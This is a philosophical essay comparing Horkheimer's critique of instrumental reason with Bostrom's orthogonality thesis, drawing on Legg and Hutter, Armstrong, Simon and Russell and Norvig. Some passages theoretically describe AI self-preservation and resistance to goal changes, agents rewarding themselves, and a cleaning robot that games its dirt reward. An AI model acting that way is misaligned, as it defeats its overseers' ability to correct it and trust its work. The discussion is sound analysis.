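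His main example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He has no special beliefs about Tuesdays, such as that pain hurts less on them. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the slightest pain on any other day.

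Suppose he needs a tooth out. The dentist can do it on Monday with an anaesthetic, which would leave him slightly sore, or on Tuesday without one. He books Tuesday. He knows exactly how much it will hurt and that he will want to run away when the time comes, so he pays in advance and asks a friend to drive him there and lock the car. His predictions are accurate and his plan is good, and only what he wants is odd.

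Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom does not say whether he agrees, because he needs only the weaker claim that it is not necessarily unintelligent. He writes that the man could be superb at means-end reasoning and still fall short on "some kind of sensitivity to 'objective reason'" that full rationality might require. Horkheimer used "objective reason" to mean an order in reality itself. The man's failing is more modest, since he treats pain on one day of the week as if it did not count.

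A critic could reply that the man is bad at means-end reasoning after all. On Monday he pays to arrange something that he would pay to escape on Tuesday, so he spends money twice and ends up in pain. This leaves him worse off over his whole life, but he never chooses badly by the preferences he has at the time. Bostrom's definition also allows for such flaws, since he says that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain. Later he discusses agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability. A bookmaker could offer such an agent a set of bets that each look good to it but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom points out that an agent that never bets loses little by having such beliefs and may save itself some thinking.

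Bostrom prefers the thinner concept because it is more useful for predicting what a system will do. A bank that fears a safe-breaker, for example, needs to know how good he is with locks and what he wants to steal. A proof that his way of life is irrational would not help. Bostrom accepts that questions about whether a machine's conduct is rational or moral matter in other ways, but he does not want them to distract people from machines that are irrational or immoral yet still very powerful.

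Defining intelligence as skill with means leaves final goals open, but this does not prove the thesis, because a definition does not settle everything that goes along with the thing it defines. The definition of height, for example, does not mention weight, yet no healthy adult two metres tall weighs ten kilos. Similarly, great skill with means might be impossible without something else that brings certain goals with it. The most obvious candidate is knowledge.

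### Three ways round Hume

A more intelligent agent usually knows more. If some beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, and if enough intelligence always leads to those beliefs, then all sufficiently intelligent agents will share some motives. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* calls this the motivating belief objection. If Hume's theory of motivation is true, the objection fails. But many philosophers reject that theory, so Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume's theory is false.

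One relies on a standing desire that overrides the agent's beliefs. A spy may come to believe that he should not deceive his neighbours, and feel moved by that belief, but lie to them anyway because he cares more about his country. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* says that a staunch believer in moral facts would probably reply that moral beliefs would override any such desire. But this would refute Bostrom only if it were true of every possible mind. It doesn't seem to be true of human minds, given how often people do what they sincerely believe to be wrong.

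An agent might also become as intelligent as you like without acquiring the beliefs in question. The sand-counter has to be right about tides to count well, but it may not need a view about whether counting is worthwhile. The review compares this to an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who claimed that evolution favours whatever helps creatures to survive, which need not be true belief. That argument is more sweeping than Bostrom needs, and many philosophers dispute it. An agent that was wrong about everything would plan badly, but Bostrom needs only an agent that lacks one kind of belief. He later applies the same idea to moral facts.

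Finally, Bostrom suggests that a highly intelligent system might have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires. He calls such a system an "optimization process". If its builders could direct it towards any goal, a theory about how beliefs motivate people would not apply to it. The review describes such a system as hard to imagine and notes that it is unclear what counts as corresponding to a belief. Another difficulty is that Bostrom's own definition of intelligence includes prediction, and whatever inside a system represents what will happen next looks rather like a belief.

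Bostrom presents these as possibilities. They show that someone who rejects Hume can still accept the orthogonality thesis. A positive argument for the thesis has to come from attempts to construct intelligent agents with arbitrary goals, and these attempts depend on a more exact account of what intelligence is.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already proposed such an account. Both later worked at Google DeepMind. They collected definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and other experts, looked for what these had in common and arrived at a sentence of their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula:

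Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for universal intelligence, and π stands for the agent. An agent is any rule that takes the whole history so far and produces the next action, perhaps with some randomness. Legg and Hutter place no limits on what is inside it, so it could be a program, an impossibly large table of ready-made answers or a person pressing buttons.

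The environment, μ, is a rule that takes the same history and produces what the agent perceives next. Each perception consists of an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins in every round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The coins are the observation, and the agent gets a reward only if it guessed correctly. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times out of ten, two heads will come up in 81 per cent of rounds, and an intelligent agent will notice this and change its guess to two.

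V(π, μ) is this agent's expected total reward in this environment. Legg and Hutter had to decide how to compare early rewards with late ones. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for eighty rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 each time. After a hundred rounds the explorer has 36 and the other agent about 90, but after a thousand the explorer is ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want the result to depend on an arbitrary degree of patience, so they included only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, and each environment then determines how much early rewards count.

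E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all have equal weight. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ, and the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes twenty has about one in a million.

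This weighting is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that get the most weight.

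The measure ranks some familiar systems sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, and a crude program that learns which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, scores highest. It considers every environment in E, weighs each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test is therefore not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A different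 weighting would change which agents score highest, but rewards would still come from the environment.

Legg and Hutter put them there for a practical reason. An agent with a built-in goal can only have that goal, and many agents cannot understand instructions in words. A reward signal works for almost any goal, just as a trainer can use treats to teach a dog any trick it can perform. They conceded that this is not quite accurate, because rewards do not come from the outside world. When a person touches a hot stove, the pain arises inside the person. A more accurate model would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They included the goal system in the environment for simplicity. They did not want the agent to control it, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, much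 as people take drugs.

We can return to the factory and pretend that E contains only two environments, one that rewards bandages and one that rewards bullets. Each takes three bits to describe, so each has a weight of 1/8. An agent that makes whatever earns a reward might expect 0.9 in both, so its universal intelligence is 0.9/8 + 0.9/8 = 0.225. Another agent makes bandages perfectly but refuses to make bullets whatever the reward. It gets 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so it scores 0.125. On this measure, its refusal makes it less intelligent. Legg and Hutter say that understanding, consciousness and emotion matter for their purposes only so far as they affect performance, and the same would have to apply to an ability to judge whether a reward is worth having.

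By Bostrom's definition, however, the second agent could count as highly intelligent, since it is excellent at getting what it wants. Bostrom's agents differ in their final goals, whereas in Legg and Hutter's account every successful agent pursues reward, at least as a means, and the environment determines what earns it. In both accounts, no goal is more intelligent than another. But Υ is an awkward measure of a paperclip-maximiser's intelligence, because a machine that wanted only paperclips would ignore rewards for anything else unless they helped it make more paperclips.

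### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, used AIXI to argue for the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thought that even "intelligence" had too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better word. He conceded that the thesis is false when taken literally, so he set aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need, say, twenty years each time it checked what they were. He then defended the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He saw no need to argue separately for less intelligent agents, because one can always make an agent stupider.

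Armstrong first pairs a goal with a reward signal, which is possible for any goal whose achievement one can measure. AIXI will then pursue that goal as effectively as anything could. Since AIXI cannot exist, he imagines a super-agent like it whose task is to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve the super-agent's goal there. The machine would be highly intelligent and have that goal. He argues that the designer's impossibility does not make the machine impossible.

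Armstrong then spells out what someone who denies the thesis must believe. There must be some goal, G, that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. Then a designer with unlimited resources could not build such an algorithm, and neither could a human society after a million years of well-funded effort. No form of training or evolution could produce one either. The critic must also say that a rich and determined society could not itself achieve G, and Armstrong thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature.

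The super-agent adds less to this argument than it seems to. If something about minds prevents a brilliant agent from having goal G, the super-agent will discover this and give up. Assuming that it succeeds means assuming that such an agent is possible, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong himself says that the other claims follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. But he does make his opponents name a goal and explain why a brilliant agent couldn't have it, and it is hard to think of such an explanation for the goal of counting sand.

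The determined society is a weaker example, because it may have G only as an instrumental goal. Armstrong suggests that a powerful being could motivate people to design an algorithm by threatening to destroy them if they fail. In Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an alien instead offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. Yudkowsky says we would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many. This is plausible, and it shows that great skill can serve a silly aim, but we would be making the paperclips for the money. The argument still depends on the premise that a mind could want paperclips for their own sake and plan just as well.

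Armstrong claims less about machines that people could actually build. If programmers write an AI's utility function as a separate part, they can replace it without changing the AI's planning, which makes the thesis "trivially true". He recognises that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans have no such part. For these he appeals first to the variety of human motives, citing saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and crowds who enjoyed public executions. He argues that if we can build a human-level AI at all, we can probably build one with any goal that some human has had, and then use that goal as a starting point for stranger ones.

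This is good evidence that very different aims are compatible with human intelligence. It is weaker evidence that a mind could have a single aim, since even serial killers have ordinary desires, such as for food and housing. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for AI systems that we could build, not to have proved it. He thinks it matters to their designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals.

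## Do Horkheimer and Bostrom describe the same faculty?

Horkheimer would have accepted Armstrong's warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, since he had said much the same about the science that served the Third Reich. It is less clear that he and Bostrom were writing about the same ability, although their definitions sound alike.

| | Horkheimer's subjective reason | Bostrom's intelligence |
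|---|---|---|
| What it does | Classifies, infers, calculates probabilities, fits means to ends | Predicts, plans, fits means to ends |
| What it can serve | Any endeavour, good or bad | More or less any final goal |
| What lies beyond it | Objective reason, the whole of which it is a part | Possibly a fuller rationality, with faculties that intelligence lacks |
| Who has it | Human beings in a society | Any possible agent |
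| What the author claims about it | It came to dominate over several centuries | It could go with almost any final goal |
| Which ends it serves in practice | Self-interest and self-preservation | Whatever the agent wants, with self-preservation usually as a means |
| Why the author describes it | To criticise a loss | To predict what systems will do |

### What the two accounts share

Horkheimer's and Bostrom's examples each fit the other's concept. Bostrom's sand-counting machine has plenty of subjective reason, since it classifies grains and calculates tides without evaluating whether the total is worth knowing. The powerful groups in Horkheimer's argument about dictatorship are intelligent in Bostrom's sense if they plan their coup well.

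Both Horkheimer and Bostrom allow that a mind could have more than the ability to reason about means. Horkheimer regarded this ability as part of a wider reason that can also judge ends. Bostrom says, more tentatively, that an agent with impeccable instrumental rationality might lack "some other faculty constitutive of rationality proper", or one it would need to understand moral facts fully.

Theodor Adorno, Horkheimer's co-author, applied the idea of subjective reason to computers. Hayner's *Maschinendämmerung* (2025) quotes a 1964 radio talk in which Adorno said that cybernetic machines could do some of the subjective reasoning people prided themselves on, and do it better than thinking people. Adorno thought this showed how empty such thinking is once it has lost its content. He said that people who devote themselves to it become less perfect copies of the machines. He thought the humane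 use of computers would be to relieve people of this work so that they could seek knowledge that their premises do not already contain. Bostrom is more interested in what a machine might do with this ability, which matters even if Adorno was right that the ability is empty.

Few of Adorno's successors have pursued the subject. In *Kritische Theorie und künstliche Intelligenz*, Schubert (2026) finds critical theory, the tradition Horkheimer helped found, astonishingly quiet about AI. He suggests that one could see AI as the completion of instrumental reason, but he considers Horkheimer's critique one-sided because it largely ignores what instrumental thinking has done for knowledge, freedom and medicine. In an article that shares Horkheimer's title, *The Eclipse of Reason*, the Italian sociologist Ferrarotti warns that technical progress, including AI, might let instrumental values overcome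 final ones. The critique of Bostrom that draws on *Dialectic of Enlightenment* is about existential risk. Nobody seems to have published a substantial comparison of Horkheimer's subjective reason with the orthogonality thesis, so the comparison here is based on the two primary texts.

### A history and a possibility

Horkheimer was writing about people who, over several centuries, had stopped believing that reason could judge their ends. Bostrom's thesis also covers agents that nobody has built and perhaps nobody ever will. Evidence against one account may therefore not count against the other. If historians showed that medieval Europeans already thought of reason as a mere tool, this would weaken Horkheimer's account but make no difference to the orthogonality thesis. A proof that no intelligent machine could have counting grains of sand as its final goal would refute Bostrom, but Horkheimer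 could still be right about modern Europe.

Horkheimer thought that modern societies had become better at finding means while losing the ability to judge ends. If he was right, one ability can improve while the other declines, at least in a society. That possibility is close to what Bostrom's thesis requires, and it is the one logical connection between the two accounts. A critic who uses Horkheimer to argue that the two abilities can never separate has to explain how they did so in Horkheimer's own account.

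But Horkheimer's history gives only modest support to Bostrom's claim about individual minds, because a society is not a single agent. An arms manufacturer may plan brilliantly for a purpose that hardly any of its employees would choose, because each of them is just doing a job. Its skill can lead to a terrible result even if nobody in the company has that result as a final goal.

Interpreters also disagree about why reason narrowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horkheimer blamed irrational social arrangements in the 1930s but rationality itself in the 1940s. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) argues that readers who think *Dialectic of Enlightenment* treats the corruption of reason as inevitable get its message backwards. It reads the book as saying that some people's domination of others debased reason, and that ending this domination would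 make a fuller form of reason possible. If reason narrows by its own nature, we might expect reasoning machines to be narrow too, but if unjust societies narrowed it, people in a better society might build machines that reason differently. Bostrom could accept either account, because even in a better society someone could build a machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand.

### Self-preservation

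Horkheimer and Bostrom both expect reasoning agents to protect themselves, but self-preservation plays a different role in each account. For Horkheimer, it is the end that remains when reason can no longer support any other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people seek the protection of powerful groups and come to value happiness, health and wealth only for their usefulness. He even listed relaxation among the practical purposes that words may serve. A clerk might sleep well so that he can work, work so that he can pay the rent, and pay the rent so that he has somewhere to sleep, without being able to name any purpose beyond these.

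Horkheimer and Adorno found an early image of this in the *Odyssey*. Odysseus tells the Cyclops, a one-eyed giant who is eating his crew, that his name is "Nobody", and the trick helps him escape. They took this to show what a person can lose through self-preservation, because Odysseus saves his life by denying that he is anyone.

Bostrom notes that an artificial agent need not place any final value on its survival, but if its goal lies in the future, it has an instrumental reason to survive. The sand-counter avoids the incoming tide because it could not count if it were wrecked, but it would let someone break it up for parts if a better machine could then finish the count. Bostrom considers keeping one's final goals in a sense even more fundamental than survival. Unlike Odysseus, who gave up his name and kept his body, a software agent that can switch bodies or copy itself exactly need not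 care about any particular body, provided that something continues to pursue its goal.

Bostrom's argument also helps explain why Horkheimer tied subjective reason, which can serve any end, to self-preservation. Staying alive is useful for almost any long-term purpose, so people who reason well about means will usually protect themselves, whatever they ultimately want. An observer could easily conclude that they cared only about survival. This does not fully vindicate Horkheimer, who thought that survival really had become the only end left for many people. Bostrom agrees that survival is usually one of our final goals, but his theory does not explain why it would displace the others, which Horkheimer tries to explain through his account of society.

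Horkheimer and Bostrom also fear different things. Horkheimer's clerk has lost sight of any purpose beyond keeping going, and Ferrarotti has a similar worry about a society in which instrumental values win. A machine that makes paperclips has the opposite problem, because it judges everything by one final goal and has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. Bostrom contrasts such agents with humans, who often seem happy to let their final goals drift. The paperclip-maximiser is therefore a poor model of the society that Horkheimer criticised, although both treat forests as raw material.

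Hayner considers the hope that a thinking machine might free thought from self-preservation altogether, since a machine need not fear death. He objects that giving thought that serves self-preservation a life of its own would not end it. Bostrom's argument is a more exact objection, because a machine with a long-term goal does not need to fear death to protect itself. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* attributes a similar view to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The hope is more reasonable for machines without long-term goals, since a program whose only goal is to finish one sum in the next second gains nothing by surviving until tomorrow.

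### Is the quarrel only about a word?

Horkheimer and Bostrom may differ only in how they use words, like a Londoner who says a flat is on the first floor and a New Yorker who says the same flat is on the second. Bostrom can define "intelligence" as he likes, and Horkheimer never denied that people can calculate means. If Bostrom is writing about one part of reason, and Horkheimer's complaint is that people neglect the rest, both can be right.

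We can test whether Horkheimer and Bostrom describe the same faculty by replacing "reason" and "intelligence" with "skill with means". The orthogonality thesis is then that more or less any level of skill with means could go with more or less any final goal. Horkheimer's complaint is that modern people treat skill with means as the whole of thinking, and so let whoever has the most power set their ends. Both claims are still substantial, but they do not contradict each other.

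Horkheimer and Bostrom use similar wording to make different claims. When Horkheimer wrote that thought serves any endeavour, "good or bad", he was describing theories he opposed, which hold that thought has no other function. Bostrom says that the search for good plans can serve any goal, and he leaves open whether minds can do more than plan. Horkheimer's criticism of those theories is therefore not a criticism of Bostrom's definition.

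Horkheimer could reply that the choice of word matters. People admire intelligence and defer to it, so if engineers use the word for skill at finding means to an end and then promise "superintelligence", the public may assume that such a machine has everything a mind should have. This worry is reasonable, but Bostrom was trying to prevent that assumption. His definition lets him say that a superintelligent machine might have a worthless goal, which would sound contradictory if "intelligence" included wisdom. The objection is stronger against people who use his vocabulary but forget that warning.

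Horkheimer and Bostrom may disagree about more than terminology. Schubert quotes a passage in which Horkheimer compared reason to a machine that has thrown off its pilot and is racing blindly into space. Horkheimer wrote that reason had become irrational and stupid at the moment of its completion. If he meant only that reason now serves stupid purposes, Bostrom could agree. But he may have meant that reasoning itself gets worse when it excludes questions about ends. In that case, a mind that never questioned its goal could not become arbitrarily good at planning, and the orthogonality thesis would be false.

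Horkheimer's evidence for this stronger claim comes from societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument that people dominate nature to preserve themselves, but destroy themselves by destroying nature. In Bostrom's terms this is bad planning, since people who wanted to survive chose means that threaten their survival. This does not show that they needed better ends to plan better. A forester who cares only about income from timber over the next two hundred years already has a good reason not to fell every tree.

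### Four claims to keep apart

Someone who uses Horkheimer against Bostrom may be making any of four claims. Each needs different evidence, and accepting one does not commit anyone to the others.

One claim is that the concept of intelligence as skill with means is a product of history. Horkheimer said something very similar about reason, and Bostrom need not deny it. The concept of temperature has a history too, but we cannot tell from that history whether a particular claim about temperature is false. A history of the concept of intelligence could make us suspicious of the orthogonality thesis if it showed that people adopted the concept for reasons unrelated to what minds are like, but we would still have to examine minds to find out whether the suspicion was justified.

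Another claim is that the thesis's concept of intelligence covers only part of intelligence. As a remark about how people use the word, this doesn't affect the thesis. It threatens the thesis if skill with means cannot reach a high level without the missing part. Bostrom's phrase "some other faculty" suggests that the missing part is separable. Schubert quotes the philosopher Peter Bulthaup, who trained as a scientist, for a different view. Bulthaup thought that the same mind appears both in educated people and in technicians who can only think instrumentally. This may be true of human beings, but extending it to every possible mind would require a further argument.

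A critic may also claim that reason can judge ends. Horkheimer wanted a form of reason that could, while Bostrom takes no side. Dung explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis would also have to claim that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. Relieving pain may be a better end than counting sand, but this doesn't refute the thesis if a highly intelligent machine could fail to see it, or see it and not care. If reason can't judge ends, Horkheimer's hope for a wider reason fails, though he could still be right that people once believed in it.

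The remaining claim is that intelligence and ends are separable in real systems. Horkheimer thought they had become separated in modern institutions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that classical decision theory assumes this separation by treating an agent's knowledge and preferences as independent variables. Variables that are independent in a model may still describe things that always change together. If engineers found that intelligence and ends changed together in every system they could build, the orthogonality thesis might survive, because Bostrom claims only that other combinations are possible. But his warning about superintelligence would lose much of its force, because nobody could build the machine he warns about.

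## Is the instrumental concept of intelligence a product of history?

Horkheimer's 1941 essay "The End of Reason" and his later book *Eclipse of Reason* both describe how Europeans came to think of reason as skill in choosing means to ends. If he was right, Bostrom adopted a concept of intelligence that people in other centuries would have found strangely narrow. But Horkheimer wavered about when this change began, and the writings of economists and computer scientists from the 1940s onwards support only part of his history.

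### From myths to factories

*Eclipse of Reason* starts its account with thinkers who argued that people had made up the gods. Horkheimer noticed that these critics had to rely on concepts they took to be true of the world, so their attacks on myth left them with a new belief in an objective order. The Pythagoreans' theory of numbers, for instance, came out of myths about the stars, and Plato turned it into his theory of Forms. An astronomer who stops worshipping the planets but thinks their orbits express a perfect harmony still believes in objective reason.

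Later philosophers took over work that priests had done. In the seventeenth century, Spinoza used definitions and proofs, as in geometry, to try to show how people should live. Eighteenth-century Enlightenment writers attacked the Church in the name of reason, but Horkheimer thought they did more damage to philosophy. The Church survived as one institution among others, which people could accept or reject, but metaphysics did not survive, because anyone who claimed to know the highest good now had to produce evidence for it, as priests did.

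Scientists and positivist philosophers then decided that no such evidence existed. "The End of Reason" illustrates the result with a passage from John Locke, who noted in the late seventeenth century that the English word "reason" could mean true principles, deductions from them, or a cause, especially a final cause, which is the purpose for which something exists. Locke also divided reasoning into discovering truths, putting them in order, seeing how they connect and drawing the right conclusion. Horkheimer observed in 1941 that people still regarded all of this as rational except for the final cause. An astronomer may discover truths about the moon and draw conclusions from them, but her colleagues would not consider it rational for her to say what the moon is for.

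Industrial society rewarded the kind of reason that remained. According to the essay, the Protestant Reformation trained people to subordinate their lives to distant ends instead of surrendering to the moment. They worked at first for their salvation, and later for work itself, profit or power. A weaver who had needed an overseer to keep him at the loom now stayed there out of conscience. Merchants put a price on everything, and Horkheimer thought this habit allowed philosophers to treat the world as a mass of interchangeable data. Then large firms mechanised their offices. Horkheimer wrote that an accountant had once needed intelligence as well as dexterity, but that modern employees needed only to react quickly and correctly.

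The essay also deals with a puzzle in Horkheimer's definition, which is why a skill that can serve any goal should end up serving self-preservation. Horkheimer granted that Locke had defined reason without regard to external goals, and that this seemed to contradict a definition in terms of self-interest. He answered that neutral procedures suit whatever self-interest requires. Where people must compete to live, they will mostly use a neutral tool for their own advantage. This answer is reasonable, and it attributes the bias to the society rather than the tool.

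The early parts of this history are easier to accept than the last. Natural philosophers' books show that they largely stopped looking for purposes in the heavens. But Horkheimer also claimed that assembly lines could not have replaced medieval workshops until conscience had replaced outside pressure in making people work, and he credited much of that change to Protestantism. Catholic Belgium was the first country on the Continent to industrialise, so Protestantism, at least, was not essential. The essay quotes many philosophers but no factory records, so it leaves open whether the changes in theory and the changes at work caused one another or merely happened in the same centuries.

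### Was reason narrow from the start?

Horkheimer denied that reason became diseased at some particular moment, although this history suggests a fall from an earlier and better condition. Near the end of *Eclipse of Reason*, he wrote that the disease of reason was that it "was born from man's urge to dominate nature", and he traced it back to the first human being who looked at the world as prey. He had already remarked in the 1941 essay that reason and efficiency had always been closely linked. Fitting means to ends does not require Protestantism or factories, since a hunter does it when he works out where the deer will come to drink.

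In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno summarized the idea in one sentence: "Myth is already enlightenment, and enlightenment reverts to mythology." A farmer who sacrifices a goat to bring rain illustrates the first half. Like an engineer, he has a theory about what causes rain and a plan for getting some. The second half means, roughly, that modern people submit to their own creations as their ancestors submitted to gods. In the 1941 essay, Horkheimer cited economic crises, which people cause but suffer as if they were natural disasters.

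Horkheimer came to regard the mastery of nature as a disease between 1938 and 1942, according to *The Cunning of Unreason and Nature's Revolt* (Denham, 1997). In 1935 he had complained only that people exercised their power over nature without a common plan, as a weapon in their struggles with one another. In 1937 he blamed unemployment and economic crises on a social order that left the means of mastering nature in the hands of opposed interests. Before the change, he would have asked who was going to get the electricity from a new dam, and afterward he would also have asked whether the valley was only a place to store water.

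By 1947 Horkheimer thought that people treated nature as a mere tool. In a passage reproduced in Rollins College's *Max Horkheimer, "The Revolt of Nature"*, he wrote that their exploitation of it "has no aim set by reason, and therefore no limit". Bostrom also expects very capable agents to use up nature without limit, but his agents do have an aim, and almost any aim gives them a use for more matter and energy. He points out that even a machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, so a definite and modest aim does not guarantee a limit. Horkheimer could reply that reason would never have set that aim, or would have set it beside others that matter more.

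The date of reason's decline matters because Horkheimer accuses modern people of having degraded reason. If the decline came late, the accusation means that people once had a fuller kind of reason and lost it. We can check that claim by looking for this fuller reason in earlier history, but Horkheimer's own remarks make it hard to find. He wrote in 1941 that Europe's great decisions had differed in being far-sighted or near-sighted, "not in the nature of their ends", because the upper classes always wanted to keep their privileges. He also quoted Voltaire's admission that he and his friends had never intended to enlighten shoemakers and servants.

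If reason was narrow from the start, it has lost nothing, and we need some other ground for saying that it ought to be broader. Shea discusses a dilemma that the philosopher Georg Lohmann raised about this. If Horkheimer condemns instrumental reason by appealing to a deeper truth about reality, he is doing metaphysics, although he has just described the end of metaphysics. Without such a truth, he is only expressing a dislike. Shea thinks Horkheimer did have a standard, roughly that good thinking respects the difference between a thing and our concept of it. In the 1930s Horkheimer had offered his principles only as provisional, but he treated this standard as valid for all times, and so in Shea's view he slipped back into metaphysics without meaning to.

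An early origin also gives Bostrom some support. If every creature that has to find food begins by reasoning about means, such reasoning looks less like a habit of modern Europeans and more like something that minds in general share. But the support is limited, because a faculty that grew out of an urge to dominate first served one particular end, as the hunter's reasoning served the need to eat.

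The texts fit best with the more moderate account in the first chapter of Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason*, on which people have always reasoned about both means and ends, but reasoning about means has gradually taken over. The 1941 essay describes reason as always serving self-preservation, yet able to "recognize and denounce the forms of injustice". On this account, reason is degraded when the balance between the two kinds of reasoning is upset, as it would be if a hospital's accountant began deciding which patients to treat. The essay by the Institute for Social Ecology also supports this account, since it quotes Horkheimer and Adorno's aim of preparing "a positive conception of enlightenment", which would be pointless if reason could not be repaired. Denham quotes a similar statement from *Eclipse of Reason*, that philosophers should encourage mutual criticism between subjective and objective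 reason instead of playing one against the other.

On this account, Horkheimer has to show that people's judgments about ends once restrained their calculations more than they do now, but not that reason ever ruled the world. He gives little evidence of such a change beyond the history of philosophy.

### What others were writing in the 1940s

The idea of a skill that serves any end is much older than factories. More than 2,300 years ago, Aristotle described in the *Nicomachean Ethics* a capacity, usually translated as "cleverness", for finding the actions that lead to whatever target one has set. He thought it deserved praise if the target was noble and was mere villainy if the target was bad. This comes close to Bostrom's concept of intelligence. But Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom, which also requires the right target, and he would not have accepted cleverness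 as the whole of practical reason. So only the later promotion of cleverness to that position needs a modern explanation.

In 1944, the year of Horkheimer's lectures at Columbia, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They were looking for mathematical principles that would define "rational behavior" for people in an economy. Their theorem about utility concerns a person who has to choose between gambles. If the person's preferences meet a few conditions, we can give every outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The conditions are roughly as follows:

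- The person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never run in a circle.
- If one outcome lies between a better and a worse one, there is some gamble between those two that the person finds exactly as good as it.
- Replacing a prize in a gamble with one that the person likes better always makes the gamble better.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Suppose we set the utility of tea at 1 and of milk at 0. We offer him either a cup of coffee or a glass that will contain tea with probability p and milk otherwise. If he has no preference between them when p is 0.7, coffee has a utility of 0.7 for him. We can now predict that he will choose coffee over a fifty-fifty gamble between tea and milk, which has a utility of only 0.5.

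The conditions concern only the pattern of his preferences. If he preferred hemlock to tea, the same calculation would work, and he would count as equally rational as long as his preferences were consistent. But the theorem does not imply that reason cannot judge ends, since a saint's preferences and a poisoner's can both satisfy the conditions. It becomes the kind of theory Horkheimer attacked only if someone adds that preferences need only be consistent to be rational, a claim that no mathematics proves.

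The political scientist Herbert Simon published *Administrative Behavior*, a study of how organisations make decisions, in 1947, the same year as Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason*. Simon accepted the conclusions of logical positivism as his starting point. He divided decisions into factual elements, which observation can test, and value elements, which it cannot. One of his examples is an army manual that tells the infantry to aim for surprise because successful attacks depend on it. Simon separated this advice into a command to attack successfully and factual claims about what makes attacks succeed. Experience can correct the factual claims, but nothing can show that the command is true or false. For Simon, rationality meant choosing between courses of action according to some system of values.

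In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), Simon called reason "a gun for hire" that we can employ for any goals we have, "good or bad". Horkheimer had used the phrase "good or bad" in 1947 to sum up theories that he considered disastrous, while Simon used it simply to describe what reason can do. Simon's account is good evidence for Horkheimer because Simon was not answering him, yet named as his source the school that Horkheimer blamed.

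Simon also brought this concept into artificial intelligence. In 1957 he, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that compares the present situation with a goal, picks out a difference and looks for an operation that would reduce it. If it can't yet carry out the operation, its next goal is to make that possible. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father who wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery, so he has to get one from a repair shop, which means he has to let the shop know. The method can keep adding subgoals as long as there are obstacles, but it has no step for judging whether the boy should go to nursery school.

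Simon disagreed with von Neumann and Morgenstern about how well people can choose, but not about where the ends come from. He thought real people and organisations cannot calculate the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig take a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), the best-known textbook on the subject. Their rational agent chooses the action it expects to maximise a performance measure supplied by its designer, given what it has perceived and already knows. They warn that a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up could rationally tip the dirt back onto the floor and pick it up again. Bostrom cites the 2010 edition, but only in a footnote about the value of information.

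Russell and Norvig openly chose one concept of intelligence among several. They sorted definitions of artificial intelligence into four groups, according to whether a system should think like a human, act like a human, think rationally or act rationally. They preferred the last partly because one can state its standard exactly in mathematics. In their 2020 edition they questioned giving a machine a fixed objective, since people may misstate what they want. They proposed that a machine should be uncertain about human preferences and try to learn them, so its ends would still come from outside it.

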